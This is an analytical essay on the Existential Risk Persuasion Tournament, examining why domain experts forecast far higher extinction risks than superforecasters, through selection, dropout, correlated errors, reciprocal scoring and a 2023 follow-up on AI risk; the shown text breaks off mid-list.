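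For most estimates, a mistake is as likely to have made the figure too high as too low. But when a report gives a probability of one in a billion, the true figure can be only slightly lower and could be much higher, so allowing for error almost always raises the estimate. Ord and colleagues point out that the same reasoning would lower an estimate very close to 100%. They don't think the problem makes risk estimates useless. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that both are wrong.

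In the XPT, allowing for the chance of being wrong matters most for the smallest forecasts. If there is a 10% chance that the superforecasters are badly wrong about engineered pathogens and the experts' 1% is right, the superforecasters' forecast of extinction should rise from 0.01% to 0.11%, an elevenfold increase. If the experts give the superforecasters' view the same 10% weight, their own forecast falls only from 1% to 0.9%. The gap would shrink from a hundredfold to about eightfold. For AI, the same adjustments would raise the superforecasters' forecast from 0.38% to 0.64% and reduce the ratio from about eight to a little over four.

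But when a superforecaster writes 0.01%, the number may already include an allowance for having missed something, and adding another would count the same doubt twice. Ord and colleagues wrote about scientific calculations, such as those on whether the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth, which can't include the chance that they are themselves wrong. The result also depends on the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, and in the pathogen example that probability came from the experts. A superforecaster who distrusts the experts' 1% would use a smaller number and adjust their forecast much less.

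## Does the gap show that domain experts are self-selected?

Suppose that experts and superforecasters use small numbers in the same way, so that 6% and 1% express a real difference in belief about extinction by 2100. It is tempting to conclude that the experts' figure is higher because people who fear extinction choose to study it. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Both groups answered the same question and understood it in the same way.
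2. The experts in the tournament were typical of their fields.
3. The groups differed in nothing else that affects the answer.
4. The superforecasters' own route into the tournament had nothing to do with their views on extinction.

A loose definition of extinction is unlikely to explain the sixfold gap. The organisers worked hardest on making sure everyone understood the questions. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said his team had spent about six months on definitions, and participants got around three pages on what counted as a catastrophe caused by AI. Two people could still picture very different machines when they read "advanced AI".

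Apart from any self-selection, the experts differed from the superforecasters in several ways. They knew more about at least one of the risks, the institute recruited them differently, and far more of them dropped out. They may also trust theoretical arguments about events that have never happened more than the superforecasters do. Any of these differences could have produced a gap even if no expert had chosen a career out of fear.

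### Who the experts were

The institute contacted organisations directly and advertised, including on blogs and Twitter, and about 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and the institute offered places to those with the most expertise. Karger calls the result "in many ways a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months forecasting.

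The institute also selected more specialists in AI than in climate change, because more of the questions were about AI. Specialists in AI and in general long-run risks made up 47 of the 80 experts. The experts' 6% estimate for extinction from any cause might therefore have been different if the panel had included equal numbers from each field.

The institute's full report on the tournament describes the participants' backgrounds, based partly on their survey answers. The dropout figures compare the people who started with those who completed all four stages.

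| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Had attended an effective altruism meetup | 42% | 9% |
| Spent over 200 hours on existential risk in the past year | 44% | 11% |
| Dropped out | 51% | 19% |

Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider extinction risk a top priority. Experts who had attended its meetups could account for much of the gap. For the experts' median to be 6%, about half of them must have given an estimate at least that high. The 42% who had attended a meetup could make up most of that half. If all of them gave 6% or more, only another 8% of the experts, or about one in seven of those who had never attended, would need to have done the same. The median among those who had never attended could then be as low as the superforecasters' 1%.

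That is the extreme case, and attending a meetup is a weak sign of what someone believes. Even so, the tournament may have measured selection into the sample rather than into the field. A typical AI researcher doesn't go to effective altruism meetups or follow the blogs where the institute advertised. If the experts who applied were more worried than their colleagues, we can learn little from the 6% about why people become AI researchers or virologists.

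The later studies suggest that how experts are sampled affects the gap more for AI than for nuclear war. The nuclear specialists surveyed in 2024 came from across their profession, and their median estimate was still five times the superforecasters'. The broader AI panel of 2026, however, seemed less worried than the tournament's AI experts.

The figures on time spent are hard to interpret. Someone who devotes 200 hours a year to existential risk, about four hours a week, probably knows more about it than someone who doesn't, but probably also cares more about it and has more friends who do. A comparison of experts above and below 200 hours would therefore mix the effects of knowledge, prior concern and social influence.

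### What the dropouts do to the figures

Of the 80 experts, 39 completed all four stages, compared with 72 of the 89 superforecasters. The institute kept the forecasts of people who left, which limits the effect of dropout on the main medians. For instance, the median for extinction from AI includes forecasts from 29 of the 32 AI experts.

Dropout matters more for the closing surveys, where it seems to have removed the more worried people. The median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among all 29 AI experts, but 2% among the 21 whom Hadshar could match to the closing survey. The superforecasters' median was also lower among those who answered the survey, at 0.225% compared with 0.38% for the whole group. If the missing experts had stayed, the experts' figures in that survey would probably have been higher.

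The decision to join may have selected for experts who are more receptive to arguments that humanity could go extinct. Superforecasters already forecast as a pastime, so joining another tournament is ordinary for them. It is more unusual for a researcher to add months of forecasting to a full-time job, and people who make unusual choices may also be more willing to accept unusual arguments. Nobody has shown that this happened. Giving a standard personality questionnaire to the participants and to colleagues who declined would be a cheap way to test it.

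### What each explanation predicts

Everyone in the tournament was asked about every major risk, which allows some comparisons that a survey of a single field doesn't. For each explanation, the table shows roughly what we would expect if it were the main cause of the gap. The last row shows the results.

| Explanation | Specialists compared with experts on other risks | One person's estimates for different risks | Natural disasters |
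|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Specialists higher | Mostly unrelated | Groups agree |
| Fear draws people into each field | Specialists higher | Related or unrelated | Groups nearly agree |
| Recruitment through the risk community | All experts high | Related | Experts somewhat higher |
| Trust in theoretical argument | All experts high | Related | Groups agree |
| Reluctance to write small numbers | All experts high | Related | Experts higher |
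| **Result** | Equal for nuclear catastrophe, specialists higher for nuclear extinction | Strongly related | Groups agree |

Specialist knowledge and self-selection are hard to separate because either would lead us to expect specialists to give the highest estimates for risks in their own field. A nuclear expert may give a high estimate for nuclear war because of what they learned on the job, or because they took the job out of fear of nuclear war. Either way, their estimate should be higher than a pathogen expert's.

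The gap on nuclear catastrophe doesn't show that nuclear experts are self-selected, because experts in other fields gave the same median. That median was twice the superforecasters' because of something experts of all kinds had in common.

For nuclear extinction, the nuclear experts' median was 2.9 times that of experts in other fields, which was 2.6 times the superforecasters'. Multiplied together, these factors account for the whole sevenfold gap between nuclear experts and superforecasters. Nuclear knowledge, or a fear of nuclear war in particular, most naturally explains the factor of 2.9. The factor of 2.6 needs an explanation that also covers experts who never worked on nuclear weapons. Both factors are imprecise because there were so few nuclear experts, but specialism seems to account for only about half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

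### Why estimates for unrelated risks go together

The correlation between participants' estimates for different risks is hard to explain by specialist knowledge, or solely by a decision to study one of those risks.

Selection can explain it if people already differ in how fragile they think the world is. Suppose people's estimates for AI and nuclear war, on a logarithmic scale, have a correlation of 0.5 in the general population. If the people who take up AI safety are one standard deviation above average in their estimates for AI, they should be about half a standard deviation above average for nuclear war, even though nuclear war played no part in their choice. Nuclear experts should still give higher estimates for nuclear war than AI experts do, unless the correlation is close to perfect. The two groups' equal estimates for nuclear catastrophe therefore fit better with a shared outlook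 that draws people into risk work in general, or into a tournament about it, than with people choosing each field because they feared that particular risk.

Karger doesn't regard the correlation as a flaw in the study. Some participants may be far too pessimistic about everything and others far too optimistic. Or the risks may be linked, in which case a consistent forecaster should rate them all high or all low. For example, someone who expects governments to handle new technology badly has reason to worry about both AI and pathogens, and someone who expects powerful AI has reason to worry about weapons it could help build. Karger thinks the tournament can't distinguish between these two explanations.

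The results for natural disasters rule out the simplest version of the self-selection idea, that the experts were more worried about everything. Karger had thought before the tournament that this might be true, perhaps because the experts were worse at judging low probabilities. But for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids and solar flares, the experts' median was 0.004%, almost identical to the superforecasters' 0.0043%. The experts readily gave very low estimates when a geological record supported them.

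This agreement is weaker evidence against self-selection than it looks. Selection can only change a group's median if people disagree. In the invented population described earlier, estimates had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and people in the field ended up with a median ten times the population's. If the standard deviation were a factor of 1.26, and the same share of people entered, the field's median would be only 1.26 times the population's. Historical data on asteroids leave less room for disagreement, so selection would shift the median less. The institute also recruited no specialists in asteroids or volcanoes, so nobody in the tournament had entered either field out of fear of those risks.

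A difference in how much the groups trust theoretical arguments fits the pattern best. They agreed about asteroids but disagreed about AI, where the case for risk is almost entirely theoretical and past events can't settle the points in dispute. According to Karger, participants who were more worried about AI expected rapid progress to continue, thought it would be hard to align AI systems with human values, and expected people to deploy powerful systems anyway. Those who were less worried expected progress to slow and had more confidence in alignment research and regulation.

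Even if the experts gave a higher figure because they put more trust in theory, self-selection could still be involved. People who find abstract arguments about AI convincing are more likely to make a career of studying it, so the same trait could explain both why the experts entered the field and why their figure is high. Even then, the figure is inflated only if they trust such arguments too much.

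### The experts who best understood the others

If an insular group of like-minded people had pushed the experts' estimates up, the experts who best understood what others believed should have been less worried. Hadshar reports that both experts and superforecasters tended to give lower risk estimates if they had higher reciprocal scores, which measured how well they predicted others' forecasts. The five AI experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth had a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters.

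The top experts' median was lower than that of all superforecasters. But five people is a small sample, and the score may partly reward having typical views. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with moderate views will predict a moderate median well. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years.

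People who know more about the subject might also be expected to make better short-run forecasts. If they did, and if their knowledge raised their estimates of the risk, the more accurate participants should have been more worried. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

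### Could the groups just disagree about when AGI will arrive?

Superforecasters expected powerful AI later than AI experts did, but still well before 2100, so timing alone doesn't seem to explain their low figure for extinction from AI. The median date for an AI system with a long list of advanced abilities was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts. For an AI system to have written three New York Times bestsellers, the dates were 2050 and 2038.

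The closing survey tests this more directly. When both groups assumed that AGI had arrived by 2070, the ratio between their medians for extinction by 2100 fell only from about 9 to 6. The gap in percentage points grew from 1.8 to 5.

A rough calculation can divide the original gap into a part due to timing and a part due to danger. If nearly all the extinction risk from AI depends on AGI arriving by 2070, then:

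P(extinction) ≈ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction if AGI by 2070)

Dividing the AI experts' original 2% by the 6% they gave when assuming AGI implies a 33% chance of AGI by 2070. The same calculation for the superforecasters, 0.225% divided by 1%, gives 22.5%. The experts' implied chance of AGI is therefore about 1.5 times the superforecasters', and their chance of extinction once AGI exists is six times as high, which together give the original factor of about nine. This split is only approximate, because the calculation divides one median by another and the survey asked about extinction from any cause. But the disagreement about timing would have to be several times larger to explain most of the gap.

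Disagreement about economic growth could explain more of the gap than disagreement about AGI. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. When the survey told people to assume such a boom by 2070 instead of AGI, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 1% among superforecasters. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, assuming a boom closes about half of the original gap, and assuming AGI closes less than a fifth. But the superforecasters gave 1% on either assumption, so 1% may have been a stock answer for "unlikely but possible".

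The growth forecasts also bear on self-selection. The experts thought a boom was about ten times as likely as the superforecasters did. If fear of extinction alone had drawn the experts into the field, they would have had no particular reason to expect a boom. A belief that AI will be extremely powerful explains their forecasts of both growth and extinction, but people can form that belief by working in the field or already hold it when they join.

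In the institute's smaller project in 2023, Karger's team tested four explanations for why 22 people disagreed about AI: poor engagement with the other side's arguments, different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the long run, and wider differences in worldview. They found good evidence only for the last two. The concerned group initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Learning the answer to even the most informative question about events before 2030 would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one percentage point.

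The groups did disagree about how soon advanced AI would cause harm. Both expected AI to outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100; the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. For a broader set of AI disasters within the next 1,000 years, which included the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Sceptics who give a 30% chance over the long run have not dismissed the arguments and don't habitually give low probabilities, so a simple contrast between worriers and optimists describes the disagreement poorly.

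### Outside reviews and the list of earlier estimates

Reviewers outside the institute assessed its working paper in mid-2024 for The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research papers. Their reviews are *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The Unjournal later had the AI model Claude compare the reviews with the paper's 2025 journal version. That comparison, *Deep Analysis*, carries a warning that nobody has verified it, so its account of the reviews needs some caution. It lists questions about whether the institute chose its experts reasonably, whether dropout biased the results, and whether the statistical analysis went far enough. It also finds that the journal version has less on dropout than the working paper did, and no formal analysis of the bias that dropout might cause.

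The gap could also come from anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. The organisers' background material included seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Both groups saw the same list, so it could have produced a gap only if experts gave it more weight. They might have, since some would have known and respected the people who made the estimates.

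The list could also have made the gap smaller. Several of the estimates came from the risk community, and the superforecasters were supposed to provide a view from outside it. If seeing the estimates raised their forecasts too, their 0.38% for extinction from AI is higher than it would have been without the list. Giving half the participants the background material without the estimates would have measured the effect.

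### Designs that would separate the causes

The easiest test would use data the institute already holds. An analyst could divide each participant's forecast for AI by the same person's forecast for nuclear war, which removes any general tendency to give high or low numbers. If AI experts still had higher ratios than nuclear experts, the cause would be something specific to the two fields, whether knowledge or selection. Similar ratios would point to a general outlook. Comparing experts who had attended an effective altruism meetup with those who hadn't would give a first idea of how much the recruitment mattered.

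A random sample of a field would better show whether the tournament's experts were typical of their colleagues. Researchers could draw names from the author lists of journals and conferences, pay people enough that the uninterested also take part, and keep contacting those who don't reply. If people who answer only after the fifth reminder are less worried than those who answer at once, the people who never answer are probably less worried still. The sample couldn't show why the field as a whole differs from everyone else, because it would still contain only people who had chosen to enter the field.

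To learn whether domain experts are self-selected, researchers would need to know what they believed before they entered the field. They could ask several thousand science students to estimate extinction risk, and ask them again every few years, whatever career they chose. If the median student said 1%, and those who went on to study extinction risks had a median of 4% as students and 6% ten years later, selection would account for a factor of four and whatever happened after they entered the field for a factor of 1.5. The study would have to track people who leave the field, since the median can also rise because the least worried members quit. It would also have to be large, because if one student in fifty enters a relevant field, 5,000 students would yield only 100 entrants.

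Even this design can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of colleagues, because people who enter a field acquire both. A third kind of study would teach people who had not chosen to study the field. Researchers could randomly assign superforecasters to a long course on AI or pathogens, or to an equally long course on something irrelevant, and compare their forecasts afterwards. If the trained group's forecasts moved most of the way to the experts' figure, self-selection would look much less important. If the group passed a technical exam on the material but its forecasts didn't move, lack of knowledge would be a poor explanation for the superforecasters' low estimates.

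The result would depend heavily on who wrote the course. Members of the risk community would probably choose readings that had persuaded them, so a rise in the forecasts might show only that the readings were persuasive. To address this, worried specialists could write one version of the course and unworried specialists another, with the same technical exam at the end of both. If both versions moved the superforecasters in the same direction, the most likely cause would be the technical knowledge common to both versions. If each version moved its students towards its writers' view, the experts may have formed their own estimates in the same way.

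## Are superforecasters a self-selected group too?

The superforecasters in the XPT were self-selected too, although they didn't become superforecasters because of concern about extinction. They volunteered for a forecasting tournament, worked at it hard enough to finish near the top, and later agreed to spend months on questions about human extinction. Any of these steps could have favoured people with a particular view of extinction, and different steps could have favoured different views.

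### Volunteering

The Good Judgment Project recruited openly. *The Good Judgment Project Seeks Participants*, a notice from the Association for Psychological Science, invited people around the world to write questions, make forecasts or both. It directed anyone who preferred to serve as a subject-matter expert to a separate survey. The project's questions were mostly about geopolitics, so people who feared extinction had no special reason to apply.

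Other tastes did affect who volunteered. Volunteers estimated the probabilities of wars and election results for at most $250 a season, which suits people who follow the news and enjoy quantifying it. Someone who thinks such probabilities are meaningless probably wouldn't volunteer. The recruits were mostly American men with degrees. Many of those who became superforecasters were programmers or had other technology jobs, though Luckbox also mentions a plumber.

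It is hard to say how this background affects beliefs about extinction. A programmer may find arguments about dangerous AI easier to follow, or may have seen too many overhyped systems to believe them. People who enjoy geopolitics may find nuclear war easier to imagine than an AI disaster. That would fit the XPT, where superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but the experts who knew most about AI also had reasons to find an AI disaster easy to imagine.

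### Scoring well

Superforecasters were not much more educated than other volunteers. About two-thirds of superforecasters had postgraduate degrees, according to Mellers and colleagues, and almost two-thirds of the original volunteers had some postgraduate training. Superforecasters stood out more for traits already linked to accuracy, such as open-mindedness and intelligence.

They also developed scope sensitivity, which means adjusting a probability to the period, region or quantity in the question. A scope-sensitive forecaster gives a lower probability to a coup within three months than to one within a year.

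None of these traits obviously favours a low forecast of extinction. Open-minded people should be more willing than most to consider a strange argument about AI. People who are sensitive to scope should give higher forecasts for longer periods, and the superforecasters did. Their median forecast of extinction from AI was 3,800 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, compared with 150 times for the AI experts.

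Forecasters could also improve their scores by copying how others worked. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* describes how the researchers moved some of the best teammates of Warren Hatch, a volunteer, to elite teams. Hatch noticed they were gone and began to imitate them by forecasting more often, writing down his reasons and revising his forecasts as news came in. After a couple of months "it clicked", and in the second year the researchers invited him to become a superforecaster. These habits may well have made him more accurate. But if others also imitated their best teammates, superforecasters resemble one another partly because they learned from the same people.

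### Accepting the invitation

Views about extinction influenced whether some superforecasters joined the XPT. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that his team approached many superforecasters personally and posted on a forum where superforecasters arrange joint projects. Three told him that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and that they would rather do crosswords or read a book.

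Karger concludes that the superforecasters who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. If so, the tournament's 1% estimate is too high for the group as a whole, and the gap with the experts would have been wider if everyone had answered.

Three more low forecasts would barely change the median of 89 forecasts, but others may have stayed away for the same reason without saying so. In Mellers and colleagues' first survey on reasoning, 173 superforecasters replied, a response rate of 69%, so there were about 250 on the list. If the pool was still that size in 2022, little more than a third of it took part in the XPT. Good Judgment Inc. had added new people by then, so the share may have been smaller. With so many missing, the median for all superforecasters could be well below 1%, or it could be higher if the most worried were too busy to take part.

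### Shared habits

Superforecasters learned to start from a base rate and revise it often, usually by a little, because one day's news seldom justifies a large change. This works well when the base rate is sound, but small revisions take a long time to correct a bad one. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.1% for extinction from AI and raises the odds by a tenth after each alarming argument or news story. Reaching the experts' 3% would take 36 such revisions in a row. The starting point therefore matters far more than any one argument, and people with the same training are likely to choose similar base rates.

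A distrust of long chains of argument comes partly from the programme's own history, since Tetlock's early research found that people who reasoned from one big theory forecast badly. It also has a basis in arithmetic. Hadshar cites an estimate by Carlsmith, who has written on the risk of power-seeking AI, which multiplies four probabilities for the period to 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous (65%).
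- There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the systems in use then seek power in ways that do great harm, such as over $1 trillion in damage (65%).

Each figure assumes that the previous statements are true, so the probability of all four is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65, or about 13.5%. A sceptic who reduces each figure by a quarter gets 4.3%. If 89 people make the same reduction because they learned the same caution, their agreement adds little evidence that the caution is right. The multiplication can also understate the total risk, because it covers only one route to disaster.

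Many superforecasters also believe that an amateur with a good forecasting record will generally do better than an expert without one, as the superforecaster Michael Story said in Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015). The evidence comparing top forecasters with specialists is too thin to support that claim. A forecaster who holds this belief may see little reason to change their own forecast after learning that AI experts put the risk of extinction at 3%.

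### Why 89 forecasts are not 89 independent judgments

Each person's error has a part that is their own and a part they share with the group. Averaging many forecasts cancels most of the individual errors but leaves the shared one untouched. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, and everyone's errors are about equally large, then the average of n forecasts is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

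n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.1, 89 forecasters are worth about nine independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth a little over three. Recruiting more people hardly helps, since the number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. The formula describes averages, but a median has the same basic problem. Nobody can measure r for extinction forecasts, because that would require known outcomes. At a correlation of 0.3, 80 experts are also worth about three independent ones.

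The superforecasters' forecasts were probably somewhat correlated. Mellers told Luckbox that members of the elite teams corrected one another's mistakes, shared articles and debated one another's reasoning. Some superforecasters had done this for years before the XPT, so even the forecasts they made alone at its start could reflect their earlier teammates' influence.

Even separate forecasting organisations may consult the same people. The superforecaster who writes the newsletter *Telling the Future* as deneufville qualified in 2014 and now forecasts professionally for Good Judgment, Metaculus and the Swift Centre. If panels from several of these organisations agree, some of the agreement may come from shared members. This forecaster is also helping Preseen develop AI forecasters. His career gives him a stake in the reputation of forecasting, though not in any particular probability of extinction.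 He used to study catastrophes at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, so a superforecaster isn't always an outsider to risk research.

In 2021, researchers split forecasting errors into bias, lack of information and noise, or random scatter, and concluded that superforecasters owed more of their accuracy to low noise than to low bias or better use of information. A large group's median already removes much of the noise, whoever is in the group. Superforecasters' low noise as individuals therefore matters less when the median of 89 of them is compared with another group's median.

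The superforecasters could share an error even though their answers on AI extinction varied enormously, because widely scattered answers can still center on the wrong value. The fairly narrow confidence interval around their 1% estimate for total extinction doesn't rule out a shared error either.

### Who was best at predicting the others?

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested reciprocal scoring, the XPT's method for long-run questions, on questions that resolve quickly. In his interview with Rodriguez, Karger said the experiment divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. One group just gave forecasts, another earned money for accuracy, and the last earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group.

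That is good evidence for the incentive, at least where superforecasters are accurate. It doesn't show that the people who predict others best have the best views about 2100. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include this kind of measure among the ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve. Hadshar notes some evidence that it correlates with short-run accuracy, but whether it correlates with long-run accuracy is unknown.

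The table compares each group's median forecasts with those of its best fifth at reciprocal scoring (16 superforecasters and five AI experts).

| AI risk | Best fifth, superforecasters | Best fifth, AI experts | All superforecasters | All AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.46% | 0.5% | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 1.82% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
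| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.002% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.088% | 0.24% | 0.38% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower forecasts themselves for risks other than AI. For extinction by 2100, the median among the best predictors was 2.7 times as high for experts as for superforecasters, compared with nearly eight times for the full groups. But for extinction by 2050, the ratio was 40 among the best predictors and 37 overall, so experts and superforecasters who predicted others well didn't always agree more than the full groups did.

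The experts' figures come from only five people, so the median is one person's answer. If seven of the 29 AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.24% or less, five experts chosen at random from the 29 would have a median that low about one time in 13.

Hadshar offers two explanations for the superforecasters' higher scores. They may have better judgment in general, in which case their low forecasts deserve more weight, or they may be a small social group whose members know one another's views. The second explanation has some support, because superforecasters did better only at predicting one another's views.

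Superforecasters predicted experts' forecasts as well as the experts did, which could count in their favour. If people find their own group easier to predict, the experts had an advantage, and superforecasters may have made up for it with skill. But the experts may have had no such advantage, since they came from several fields and many had probably never met.

A tendency to assume that others agree with you explains only part of the pattern. An expert who gave 0.24% could easily guess that superforecasters gave about 0.38%. By the same logic, the superforecasters who predicted best should have been close to their own group's median. Their median for catastrophe by 2100 was close, at 1.82% compared with the group's 2.13%, but their median for extinction by 2100 was less than a quarter of the group's.

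The institute could use data it already has to distinguish between the two readings. It could rank the members of each group only on how well they predicted the other group's forecasts, so that nobody would gain from being familiar with their own group. If the best predictors still gave much lower forecasts, that familiarity would be a poor explanation.

### Selection for accuracy is different

Defenders of the comparison can accept much of this and still reply that the two groups were selected differently. Believing that extinction is likely is a direct reason to join the risk community, whereas the Good Judgment Project chose people for their forecasting scores on other subjects.

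This answers the charge that superforecasters earned their title because of what they believed about extinction, but a trait that improves short-run scores could also lower estimates of extinction risk. Strict selection can turn even a weak correlation into a noticeable bias. The top 2% on any normally distributed trait average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If that trait has a correlation of −0.2 with the logarithm of people's extinction estimates, the top 2% will average about half a standard deviation below the mean on that logarithm. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, as in the invented population described earlier, their median estimate will be about a third of everyone else's. That would be more than half of the XPT's sixfold gap on a logarithmic scale.

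The best evidence against a link between accuracy and low extinction estimates is the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. But all the superforecasters in that comparison had already been selected for accuracy, which makes any link harder to detect. A better test would also put the extinction questions to the Good Judgment Project's ordinary volunteers, including those who scored badly. If they also gave about 1%, selection probably didn't lower the superforecasters' figure. If they gave 5%, it probably did, but that alone wouldn't make the lower figure wrong, since better judgment could produce both high scores and low estimates.

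## Did the generalists engage with the arguments?

The superforecasters may have given low estimates because they didn't engage with the arguments, rather than because they judged them differently. They may have known too little about AI to follow the case for danger, got tired of the tournament before anyone explained it, or never cared enough to listen. Scott Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that they knew too little. He wrote that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was probably too little for even a smart person to absorb them. He thought the same might be true of some of the AI experts, such as any who made robot arms.

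### What participants remember

Peter McCluskey, whose account of the tournament Alexander quotes, was more worried about AI than most of his fellow superforecasters. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of them suspected recent progress in AI was hype, like earlier hype that had led to disappointment. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could understand causality, and who became less sure after McCluskey recommended the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the mathematics of cause and effect. McCluskey partly blames himself. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, where worry about AI is common, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could see the field as hype, and he had no answer ready.

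The experts didn't impress him much either. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any specialist he dealt with. He saw only a small part of the tournament, though, and the experts did include well-published AI researchers. An anonymous participant on the other side of the argument similarly complained that most people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. Gaps in knowledge on both sides can explain why the debate was poor, but not why one side's forecasts were lower.

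Several participants described limited discussion. Damien Laird wrote afterwards that team members posted fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. He also doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. He had often had conversations in which both people learned something, but perhaps never in that format, and he kept wanting to set up calls. Another participant, replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, reported spending about 90 minutes on one early forecast about pandemics. Feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then this participant had forgotten the reasoning and had to rely on notes. Other people's notes often looked hasty and were hard to read.

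The number of questions made this worse. Karger's figure of about 50 hours per participant comes to about 50 minutes per question if spread evenly over 59 questions. Someone who answered only the 15 assigned questions would have had a little over three hours for each, including reading and arguing.

One participant agreed that fading effort had contributed to the lack of movement but thought other causes mattered more. This person suspected that experts tend to overrate the risks and superforecasters to underrate them, and wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

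All of this is anecdotal evidence from a handful of the 169 participants, and people with a complaint have more reason than others to write about a tournament. Fatigue also seems to have affected the experts more, since they dropped out far more often. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few of even the most active participants changed their minds. This is evidence against fatigue as the main explanation, although the most active participants may also have been the most attached to their views.

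The superforecasters and domain experts hardly debated engineered pathogens, because the organisers kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction out of the team discussions. A biology expert who took part recalled failing to persuade the superforecasters, partly because of this policy. The two groups therefore did not spend months arguing over the hundredfold gap in their forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens.

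### A second attempt, on AI alone

The institute followed up the XPT with a project on AI in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, a method in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The new design dealt with many of the complaints about the XPT.

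| | XPT, 2022 | Follow-up, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 169 | 22 |
| Subject | 59 questions on many subjects | AI risk |
| Contact between the sides | Written comments, after months of separate work | Online forum, plus a one-to-one call every two weeks |
| Payment | Prizes for forecasts and written reasons | Hourly pay for up to ten hours a week |

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. They had also stood out for working well with others and giving good reasons for their forecasts. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected each to put the risk above 10%. It began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.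 Several people in the concerned group had strong public records on short-run forecasts.

Before the discussions, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the sceptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on how AI could transform the world, and other material on the danger. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with specialists on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the most the institute would pay for, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Some of the difference came from the extra reading, much of which the concerned group presumably knew already. Even so, the generalists were engaged. The institute also reports that the sceptics tended to take longer over each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated more by email.

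Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Median, start | Median, end | Range, start | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
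| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group. The gap between the groups' medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments or the public were responding to AI more seriously than they had expected, in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. One had reconsidered how often other species went extinct after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. So at least half of them moved because of the news rather than anything a sceptic said. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting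 one who corrected a typo.

### Could each side state the other's case?

In a closing survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists had a lot in common. For a low forecast, both groups mentioned that:

- many separate things would have to go wrong;
- killing every human is very hard;
- the case for danger is mostly theory;
- people may be able to keep dangerous AI under control.

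For a high forecast, both mentioned that:

- AI is progressing fast;
- past frequencies are of little use for a technology without precedent;
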